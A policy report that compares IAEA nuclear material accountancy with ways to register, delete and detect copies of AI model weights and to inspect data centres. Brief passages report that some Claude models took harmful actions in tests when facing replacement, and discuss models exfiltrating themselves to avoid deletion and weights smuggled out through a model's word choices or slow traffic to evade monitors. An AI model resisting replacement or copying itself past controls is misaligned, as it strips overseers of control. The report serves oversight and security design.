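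Attempts to control nuclear information have gone badly. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

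Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Mark and Scher observe that much of the science behind the bomb was public before the Second World War, but that making weapons required infrastructure. Supplier controls work because turning a design into a bomb takes years of difficult industrial work. Someone who downloads a model's weights skips the equivalent stage, because the developer has already done the training. Chip controls can still slow down a country that wants to train its own frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips, but running a copy of an existing model may take only a few.

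## How IAEA safeguards account for nuclear material

Export controls govern who may buy nuclear material and equipment, and IAEA safeguards deal with what happens afterwards. Under the model safeguards agreement, the aim of safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, as quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Treaty Verification*. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for a bomb or for an unknown purpose.

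The method depends on four physical facts about nuclear material. First, it is conserved. Apart from radioactive decay and the changes inside a reactor, both of which physicists can calculate, whatever enters a building stays there until someone removes it. Second, the forms used in weapons are scarce, since plutonium occurs in nature only in traces and only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Third, nuclear material can be measured, because it has weight and gives off radiation that a detector can identify, often through the wall of a container. Fourth, the forms used in weapons are slow to make, because enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large specialised plants.

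### What a state declares

Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. It is based on INFCIRC/153, a model text that the IAEA's board approved in 1971.

The state first reports its nuclear material, and inspectors verify the report. Later reports and inspections keep this inventory up to date. Full accounting starts only when uranium or thorium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Before that, the state mainly reports imports and exports.

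The state must also describe each nuclear facility on a standard questionnaire, covering the layout, the amount and form of the material, and how it moves through the plant. For a new facility, the state should send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors compare the drawings with the actual building and list the equipment the plant needs to run. The list later helps them judge whether a plant the state says is closed could restart.

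The agency then divides each facility into material balance areas. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines these as areas where everything that enters or leaves, and the stock inside, can be measured. A state can ask for a special area around a process that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can check what enters and leaves without studying the process itself.

Safeguards also cover small holdings, but the agency gives more attention to material that is more useful in a bomb. It measures this in effective kilograms. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the agency multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, so 625 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4% equals one effective kilogram. A laboratory that normally uses less than one effective kilogram is a "location outside facilities" and has lighter reporting duties.

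### How much matters, and how soon

A significant quantity is roughly how much nuclear material it takes before the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb with it. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

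A timeliness goal is the longest the IAEA wants to wait between a diversion and its detection. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives a goal of one month for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The goals roughly follow the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
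|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
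| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times apply to a state that has already built and tested its conversion plant and made every non-nuclear part of the bomb. They exclude transport and final assembly. A state this well prepared could turn diverted plutonium metal into finished bomb parts in 7–10 days, long before the one-month detection goal expired. For this material, the agency can expect to detect a diversion soon after it happens, but not necessarily in time to prevent a bomb.

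Critics also say the 8 kg figure is too high. It includes an allowance for material lost in manufacture, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could probably use less. Lowering the figure would require more frequent and more precise inspections everywhere, and measurements at the largest plants are already far too imprecise to meet the current one.

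### The operator's accounts

Each facility's operator does most of the counting. Its staff record every delivery and shipment, and usually once a year they take a physical inventory, measuring all the nuclear material on the site. A national authority checks these accounts and sends reports to the agency. In Britain, universities and small businesses that hold nuclear material must also keep accounts, according to the nuclear regulator, ONR.

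This arrangement saves the agency much work, but it relies on competent national authorities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports that some states had still not set up the accounting system their agreements require. Some national authorities also lacked legal powers, technical skill or independence from the operators they supervise.

At the end of each period, the operator works out how much material is missing from the accounts:

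*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but its staff find 517 kg. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 100 − 80 − 517 = 3 kg.

A gap of 3 kg doesn't show that anyone took material, because every measurement has some error. The standard deviation measures the size of that error, and when errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add. If each of the two stocktakes has a standard deviation of 1.3 kg, and the receipts and shipments 0.5 kg each, the standard deviation of the whole balance is √(1.3² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.3²), or about 2 kg. If nobody had taken any material, roughly two balances in three would fall within 2 kg of zero, so a gap of 3 kg is not unusual.

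Analysts have to choose how large a gap to investigate. If they set the alarm at 6 kg, three standard deviations, a plant with no missing material will trigger it by chance about once in 740 balances. If someone has removed 8 kg, the measured gap will scatter around 8 kg and exceed 6 kg about 84% of the time. Setting the alarm at 4 kg would catch the same loss about 98% of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm once in every 44 balances. An agency that closes hundreds of balances a year could not investigate that many false alarms thoroughly, and the countries concerned would soon stop taking them seriously.

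A thief who took 3 kg a year would have only about a 7% chance of triggering the 6 kg alarm in any one year. Analysts can look for such slow losses by adding several years' results together. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so the errors in the stocktakes between the first and the last cancel out. In this example, the standard deviation over three years is only about 2.2 kg. By then 9 kg has gone, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would detect the loss about 86% of the time. However, the alarm could come up to three years after the first plutonium left the plant.

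### Where measurement runs out

Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant, but a significant quantity of plutonium is fixed at 8 kg. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which is meant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, has a design capacity of about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1% on that flow is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If that error is one standard deviation, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only when the apparent loss reached 240 kg. Losing 8 kg would shift the annual balance by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would barely raise the chance of an alarm.

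More frequent balances make sudden theft easier to detect. The agency's glossary describes near real time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed running figures and shares them with inspectors almost as they arise. If Rokkasho closed a balance every week, a standard deviation of 1% of the weekly flow would be about 1.5 kg, and the sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. This calculation leaves out the error in estimating how much plutonium is inside the equipment, which can be considerable. Weekly balances also offer little protection against the theft of 150 grams a week, which is again only a tenth of a standard deviation.

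Material that sticks to the inside of pipes, filters and other equipment makes the problem worse. Operators usually have to estimate this "hold-up" with computer models, which are less accurate than scales. By 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium had built up this way at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. For years, inspectors could not have confirmed from the accounts alone that nobody had stolen it.

Accounting therefore works well for reactors and storage sites, where the material comes in separate, numbered items, but much less well for large plants that handle it as powder or liquid. The IAEA has to rely more on watching those plants.

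### Inspections, seals and cameras

The balance equation is reliable only if the operator's figures are true. An operator who had removed 8 kg could record a closing stock of 517 kg when the store held 509 kg, and the accounts would look the same as if nothing had been removed. Inspectors guard against this by making their own measurements.

At a reactor or store, inspectors count the fuel assemblies, read the identification numbers and test some of the assemblies with radiation detectors. They don't need to test every assembly. Suppose a store holds 200 containers and a thief would have to empty ten of them to collect a significant quantity. If inspectors test 14 containers at random, they have a slightly better than even chance of picking at least one empty one. Testing 40 would raise it to about 90%. The agency sets a target chance of detection for each activity, and its glossary gives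 50% for gross defects in fresh fuel as an example. The operator doesn't know in advance which containers the inspectors will choose, so even a moderate chance of detection may deter a government that fears exposure.

At plants that handle powders and liquids, inspectors weigh containers and take samples for chemical analysis. A state can reject particular inspectors, so an uncooperative government can obstruct the work without formally ending inspections.

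Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors who have measured a container put a seal on it that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they normally don't need to measure the contents again. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that when inspectors hoped to return to Iran in June 2026, their first aim was to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Cameras record the places where someone might move material, such as the pond in which a reactor's used fuel cools.

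In 2025 the IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

A gap in monitoring is hard to repair, especially at a workshop that makes equipment. If a camera fails at a store of nuclear material, inspectors can measure everything again. At a workshop, they may never learn how much it produced during the gap, because they have no opening stock from which to calculate the total. The IAEA faced this problem with Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, after Iran removed monitoring equipment in 2022.

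### What the Additional Protocol adds

Counting declared material cannot reveal a plant that the state has kept secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The agency had the authority to check that a state's declaration was complete, but its means of doing so were limited. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which gives the agency more information and wider access.

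A state with a protocol in force must tell the agency about activities that involve no nuclear material, including research on enriching uranium, factories that make centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. It also declares its uranium mines and its exports of specialised equipment and materials. Exports of very pure graphite, which some reactors use, have a reporting threshold of 30 tonnes a year to any one country. Several of these declarations concern the means of making nuclear material, so the agency can look for a secret plant before it has produced anything.

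Inspectors can also visit more places under the protocol, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building at a site they are already visiting. They may wipe surfaces to collect dust, because a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal work that ended years earlier. A state can cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still answer the question they came to investigate.

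These powers don't let inspectors search anywhere at any time, and inspectors need some idea of where to look. The protocol is also voluntary. According to the *Safeguards Statement for 2023*, the agency cannot give credible assurance that a country without one in force has no undeclared material or activities.

### How the agency reaches a conclusion

Analysts in Vienna compare what each state has declared with what inspectors have found and with other sources, such as scientific papers, trade records and commercial satellite images. The agency acquired more than 2,800 of these images in 2025. A shipment that one country reports sending should appear as a receipt in another country's records. If a building has unusually heavy power lines, the state should explain them in its declaration.

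The analysts also identify the ways each country could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting reactor fuel or building a secret enrichment plant, and focus mostly on the quickest and most plausible ones. Some governments have worried that tailoring inspections to each country could allow political bias, a risk the agency tries to limit with a common method and internal reviews. Inspecting identical facilities the same way everywhere would waste much of the budget on countries that give little cause for concern.

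The agency publishes a finding for each state once a year. The strongest finding, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency draws it only for a state that has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and only after a long evaluation. A more limited finding is that declared material remained in peaceful use, which leaves open whether the state has anything undeclared. The table shows the findings for 2024, taken from the IAEA's annual summary.

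| Type of agreement | States | Finding for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 137 | All material in peaceful use in 75, declared material in peaceful use in 61, no conclusion for 1 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | Declared material in peaceful use in 31, no conclusion for 14 |
| Agreement on specific items | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful use |
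| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| Treaty member with no agreement in force | 3 | No conclusion |

Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a country, it can inspect the declared plants less often because it has more confidence that there are no secret ones. Anyone who diverted fuel from a declared plant would need somewhere to process it, and the agency has already looked for such a place.

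Even when the agency draws the broader conclusion, it has found no sign of diversion or secret activity but has not proved that there was none. For 2025 the agency again drew this conclusion for 75 states, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the agency's board. The conclusion also depends on access. Ukraine was not among the 75 because wartime conditions kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, and the agency could draw no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities.

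### States outside full safeguards

The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards. Each has volunteered a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA selects a few of them for safeguards. In 2023 it applied safeguards at ten facilities across all five countries. Their agreements also allow these states to withdraw material from safeguards. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, therefore have little experience of the intrusive inspections that most other states accept.

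India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA checks only the facilities and materials listed in their safeguards agreements, which often accompanied foreign nuclear supplies. It cannot inspect their weapons programmes. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since April 2009, so the agency monitors it mainly by satellite.

Another gap concerns countries with little nuclear material. Since the 1970s many have signed a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the checks in a comprehensive agreement. Under the original 1974 text, a state does not have to send an initial report and the agency cannot exercise its usual right to inspect, so the agency had to take a government's word that it had too little material to be worth checking. The board approved a stricter text in 2005, but existing protocols change only if the state agrees. Saudi Arabia did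 not give up its protocol until 2024. The agency stopped drawing conclusions that year about the 15 states that still had the old text in force.

Comprehensive agreements also allow a state to take material out of normal safeguards for a military use other than explosives, chiefly to fuel submarines. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, is discussing with the agency how this would work, according to *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), a statement by the Australian mission in Vienna. Inspectors would have difficulty accounting for weapons-usable uranium inside a vessel whose design and movements are secret.

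Equatorial Guinea is the only treaty member still without a safeguards agreement in force, after Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. *Viewpoint*, an article by Madden, an agency evaluator, put the number of states under safeguards at 192 in July 2026. Reaching that number took more than half a century, even though most of the states that joined late had almost nothing to inspect.

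### Staff and money

Almost 850 people work on safeguards, including more than 275 inspectors, according to an undated IAEA brochure. Together they spend over 14,000 days a year in the field and cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The average is about 11 days per location, though a large reprocessing plant takes far more and a university laboratory far less.

The agency spent about €190 million on verification in 2023, or under €150,000 per location. About €162 million came from its regular budget and €28 million from voluntary contributions. Its entire regular budget for 2026, which also pays for work on nuclear safety, medicine and farming, is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*.

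That budget has zero nominal growth, so inflation reduces what it will buy, while the amount of material under safeguards keeps rising. An older IAEA leaflet put the amount at 212,814 significant quantities. The agency can cover so much with so few inspectors because operators and national authorities do the routine counting at their own expense, and because most of the material is in heavy, numbered objects that rarely move.

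## Keeping an inventory of copies, backups and deletions

Material accountancy cannot reveal a secret copy of a model, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. Suppose a laboratory declares three stored copies of a frontier model, and during the year an employee secretly copies one onto a private drive. Inspectors later find three copies at the declared sites, so the balance is 3 + 0 − 0 − 3 = 0.

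More precise measurement would help at Rokkasho, but it would not reveal the fourth copy. A computer can already compare weight files exactly, so the laboratory's count has no measurement error and still misses that copy. Inspectors could find it only by searching the place where it is stored.

Monitoring the data that leaves a site works better than counting the copies kept there. For the fourth of its five security levels, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines storing the weights. At one megabyte per second, more than 150,000 words of text could still leave each second, but two terabytes of weights would take 23 days. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits very useful and nearly free of cost, while others expected them to fail and to disrupt normal work. A limit on the network connection also does not stop an employee from carrying the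 weights out on a drive.

### What a register could do

A register of weights would list every place where an operator may keep a model and name a custodian for each. The operator would log every transfer and stay within a cap on the number of stored copies. Any unlisted copy would be unlawful, however it came about. Inspectors could not use the register to find the fourth copy in the example, but once they had found it, they could use the log to decide which custodians to question first.

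The EU's Code of Practice already requires such a list for unreleased weights, but it sets no cap on the number of copies. A cap would have to treat stored and running copies differently. An operator can count stored files, but the number of running instances changes with demand, so it would be more practical to limit the sites and chips that may serve the model. A storage system that duplicates files automatically could count as one entry, provided the operator can say which disks it uses. Each compressed or fine-tuned version would need its own entry, since a thief could use any of them in place of the original.

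The list would help a thief find the least protected copy. A regulator could reduce that risk by holding only the number of copies and the custodians' names, and leaving the record of exact locations at the laboratory, where inspectors could read it.

### Keeping the number of copies small

Fewer copies are easier to check and defend. RAND recommends moving all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access. Because many later protections depend on this step, RAND puts it at the second security level, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professional hackers. At the third level, meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, the weights are kept on dedicated machines, and staff can use them only through software designed to make copying difficult. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, but others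 thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND also points out that one poorly protected extra copy can defeat every other precaution, so the exception at its fifth and highest level is important. That level keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve users, which are usually the most numerous. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet meet the whole fifth level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a later design for buildings that would protect models while they run, is more optimistic and relies on proven technology such as one-way data links. But these buildings would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for ordinary commercial services.

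Companies have said more about who may hold their weights than about how many copies exist. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Either company could make any number of copies without contradicting that statement.

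### Recognising an altered copy

Inspectors who find an unlisted file have to establish whether it is the registered model. The obvious tool is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same code, but changing one digit in a two-terabyte file produces a completely different code, so inspectors cannot tell from the codes that the change was small.

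Fingerprints are therefore good for confirming that a laboratory's declared copies are what it says they are, but poor for finding undeclared ones. A thief can change a model's fingerprint by compressing or fine-tuning the model, or just by reordering the units in one layer and moving their connections to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. A thief can also encrypt the weights, which then look like any other encrypted data.

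Inspectors could usually tell whether one model is a copy of another by comparing their weights directly, but they would need access to both sets, and a laboratory will be reluctant to hand over its own. They could instead put the same questions to both models and compare the answers, though this test can mistake a distilled model for a copy. Labels inside the file are no more reliable. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that anyone can strip or forge the data recording where an open-weight model came from.

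### Backups and the promise to keep old models

Any rule on backups also affects deletion. If a regulator orders a laboratory to destroy a model and the staff erase only the working copies, the laboratory can still restore it from last month's backup. Ordinary deletion may not even remove the working copies, because a computer often just marks the space as free and leaves the data there until something else overwrites it.

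A laboratory can make all its stored copies unreadable at once by destroying a single encryption key, if it has encrypted every copy, including backups, and keeps the key in one secure device. RAND recommends a central system for keys from the second level upwards, and at the fifth level a policy that leaves no other way to recover them. Destroying the key has no effect on running instances or on copies someone made without encryption.

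Some developers want to keep old models indefinitely. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve released models and, from then on, models in significant internal use. The reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models, and the speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. Another reason is that a credible promise to keep a model's weights might give it less reason to copy itself elsewhere to avoid deletion. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

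Haggstrom rejects this argument in *On model weight preservation*, saying that a company that has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking a model should not have deployed that model. The essay also describes a hypothetical model whose extreme skill at making biological weapons is discovered only after release. Keeping the weights would leave them open to theft, or to exfiltration by the model itself or a related one. Haggstrom argues that if such a case is plausible, Anthropic should not have made the promise.

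Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says the company will keep the weights except in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete them, and will try to preserve them if the company closes. The exception answers much of Haggstrom's objection if a regulator has the power to order deletion. Without an order, Anthropic has to decide for itself what counts as extreme. As a compromise, a reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested that researchers study the dangerous model offline for a fixed period and then destroy it. That seems reasonable for most cases, since investigators may need the weights to learn what went wrong.

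A register would need a separate category for models that are out of service but still in storage. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was its first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). Anthropic has committed to preserving the model's weights, so an inspector should not assume that a retired model has been deleted.

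### What regulators accept as proof of deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models since 2019. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook data. These cases are the best evidence of how a deletion order works in practice, although they concern models built with improperly obtained data, and most of the models were far smaller than today's frontier systems.

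In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to destroy, within 90 days, any model developed "in whole or in part" from the biometric data of the app's users. Because the definition was based on a model's origin, renaming or retraining a model would not have exempted it. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand records and interview staff, but the order did not require an outsider to search the company's storage. The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models, according to Mintz (2024), a law firm.

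The order also let Everalbum keep anything required by another law or pending litigation. The company had to list what it kept and why, and, within 30 days after the obligation ended, swear that it had deleted the material. A rule for frontier models would need a similar provision, because after an escape one authority could demand the weights as evidence while another demanded their destruction.

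The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops, dealt more fully with copies held by other companies. Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy its own models and 60 days to identify third parties that had received the images or models, tell them to delete everything and demand written confirmation. The order did not cover government bodies that had received copies. It also depended on Rite Aid knowing who the recipients were, which a good transfer log would show.

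A model can exist for years before anyone asks for its deletion. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but The Next Web adds that nobody knows whether the models still exist elsewhere in some form, for example through licensing.

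A sworn statement is useful because an executive who lies in one risks prison. But an executive can swear honestly and still be wrong if a storage system made duplicates that no one remembers.

### Why nobody can prove the last copy is gone

An inspector can check that a particular device no longer holds a file. The simplest test is to fill the device with fresh random data and read it all back, which shows that there is no room left for the old file. Many drives have hidden spare capacity where the file could remain, so shredding the drive is safer. Neither method shows whether other devices hold copies. Like the balance of three copies, a deletion certificate therefore covers only the places someone has declared.

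*Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that a server cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because nobody can detect the copying of ordinary data. Quantum physics offers a partial way around this. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) describes a method of encrypting data into quantum states, which generally cannot be copied. To prove deletion, the holder takes a measurement that destroys the message, then sends the owner the result. Broadbent and Islam compare this to returning a locked safe without ever having had the key. The former holder cannot read the contents later, even if the key becomes public.

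The method would not work for a model in use, because to run a model, a company has to unlock the weights and load them into chips as ordinary numbers, which it can then copy. The method might one day suit a sealed backup that nobody has opened, but *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) says existing schemes of this kind are still seriously inefficient. That inefficiency matters because frontier models occupy terabytes.

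### Counting chips instead

Chips are much easier to account for than files because they can't be copied as files can, each one is in only one place at a time, and few factories can make the advanced ones. A chip register would track each chip by a unique number from the factory to its destruction. Ansari compares such a register to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material.

The register is one of 20 hardware measures that Ansari rated for readiness in April 2026. Measures rated "near-term" need engineering but no basic research, while those rated as needing research are plausible but have no working prototype. The table gives the ratings for the measures most relevant to copying.

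| Measure | Readiness | What it could reveal about an unlisted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of trade data | Usable now | Shipments of chips that might run it |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Undeclared machines at a known site |
| Chip register | Near-term | Who should hold the chips, and whether any are missing |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Whether a chip has left its declared region |
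| Metering on the chip | Needs research | How much computing it did, but not which model |
| Secure proof of what a chip is running | Needs research | Possibly the model itself |
| Approval of large training runs by several governments | Speculative | Nothing, since copying needs no training run |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. That rules out mainland China but not Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

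Ansari's main finding is that the measures an international treaty would need most are generally the least ready. On-chip metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not the judgment of a panel of engineers, and secret projects could be further ahead. Most of the measures are also poorly suited to a rule on copying, because they are meant to monitor training and an escaped copy only has to run. Ansari found almost no work on governing models once they are running.

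### How many chips a copy needs

A model's weights take up as much space in chip memory as they do in a file. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each needs 54 GB, which fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 1,000 GB, so the weights alone take at least 13 of these chips.

| Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Fewest 80 GB chips |
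|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | 0.5 | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good gaming computer |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 |

A working copy also needs memory for the text it is handling, so the real numbers are somewhat higher. Chips with more memory reduce them. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB, which would cut the 13 chips to eight, and newer chips with 288 GB would cut them to four. An operator could also keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory and run the model slowly without any specialised chips. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training a model, so a register designed to find secret training runs could easily overlook a secret copy.

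### Which copies a chip register could catch

A chip register works best against someone who removes chips from a declared site. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 registered chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500. It should have 11,500, but inspectors count 11,484. The 16 missing chips are about 0.14% of the total, and they could hold the trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. Chips are separate, numbered objects, so measurement error can't hide the loss as it could with plutonium in a pipe.

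The operator could try to conceal missing chips by putting dummies in the racks. Inspectors would have to test nearly 500 chips at random to have an even chance of picking at least one of the 16 dummies. Checking every chip remotely would be faster. Nvidia builds secret keys into its H100s at the factory, so each real chip could sign a fresh random message, which a dummy could not do. The operator could also report working chips as scrap, so the register would need proof of destruction. Destruction is much easier to prove for a chip than for a file, because an inspector can examine the pieces.

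Chips sold before the register began are harder to deal with because nobody has a complete initial inventory of them, and smugglers have already moved some secretly. A register based on the main factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would also leave out chips made in China unless China took part. Ansari warns that these factories' dominance may not last, and cites concerns that an oppressive government could misuse a register. Even so, Ansari recommends that governments start agreeing on common standards for chip registers now, before the more advanced measures are ready.

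The register would not cover several kinds of copy. A stored file needs no AI chip, and a model of 27 billion weights can run on a gaming computer that no government is likely to register. The television boxes in the Anthropic researchers' experiment would not be registered either. A frontier model that copied itself onto rented chips would cause no discrepancy, because every chip would still be at its registered location. An unauthorised instance on a laboratory's own machines would cause none either, and 13 chips out of 11,500 are easy to miss. To find either copy, someone has to check what the registered chips are running.

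## Inspecting data centres and monitoring computing providers

No international body inspects data centres for unauthorised copies of AI models, so anyone designing such an inspection has to borrow from other industries. Brundage (2025), in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, imagines inspectors at the largest data centres making sure that chips don't go missing and that nobody carries model weights out on thumb drives. Inspectors can find missing chips by counting, but counting doesn't reveal copied weights, so they also have to watch the routes by which weights could leave the building.

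### A visit to a declared site

Suppose the data centre with 11,500 registered chips has permission to store three copies of a two-terabyte model and run it for customers. Before inspectors first visit, the operator files a declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that this be a confidential list of all hardware on the site, including chips, servers, storage, network equipment and cooling. A rule on copying would also require lists of the devices that hold weights and the cables that carry data out of the building. Inspectors could also visit during construction and compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest this as a way to rule out hidden rooms of undeclared machines.

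The inspectors count the chips and test a random sample. They run their own software on the declared storage devices, compute the fingerprint of each weight file and compare it with the register. If all three authorised copies match, they are where they should be, but there could still be an unregistered fourth copy.

To find out whether weights have left the site, the inspectors check the possible routes out. They make sure that the sockets on the storage machines are still sealed, so that nobody could have plugged in a portable drive, and review footage from the cameras at the doors. Weights could also leave on worn-out disks, which large sites replace all the time, so the inspectors match the serial numbers of disks removed since the last visit against the shredding records.

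The network is the hardest exit to check. Suppose a site sends out 100 million answers a day, each about 500 words or 3 kilobytes, for a total of 300 gigabytes. Someone who sent out two terabytes of weights over a month would add about 67 gigabytes a day, or 22%, which should stand out in the traffic records. Over a year, the same theft would add less than 2%, well within ordinary variation. The theft of 150 grams of plutonium a week poses the same problem, except that plutonium keeps its value and a year-old model may be out of date. Weights would be far easier to hide in the traffic of a site that also sends out video. The records are useful only if the operator can't edit them, so sealed devices on the outgoing cables would have to count the traffic.

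A thief who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, for instance in its choice between equally good words, without adding any traffic. Inspectors could rerun a sample of requests on a trusted machine and check that the model would plausibly have given those answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check slowed the leak more than 200-fold, so a theft that would have taken a week would take nearly four years.

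Inspectors could also test the alarms by sending out a harmless file the size of the model and timing how long the staff take to notice. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose a similar test for AI agents. Outside evaluators would tell capable models to try to escape from their closed environments, then measure how long each successful escape goes unnoticed. Charnock and colleagues know of no outsider who has yet assessed a developer's containment in this way.

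### Checking what the chips are running

An unauthorised instance on the site's own chips would pass all these checks, because its weights never leave the site. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify what a data centre's chips are doing. They designed these methods for rules on work that uses thousands of chips for months. The last column of the table covers how well each method would detect a single extra copy.

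| Method | What an inspector would learn | Value against one extra copy |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What each chip has run | High, if nobody can falsify the logs |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Low for a model that fits on one chip |
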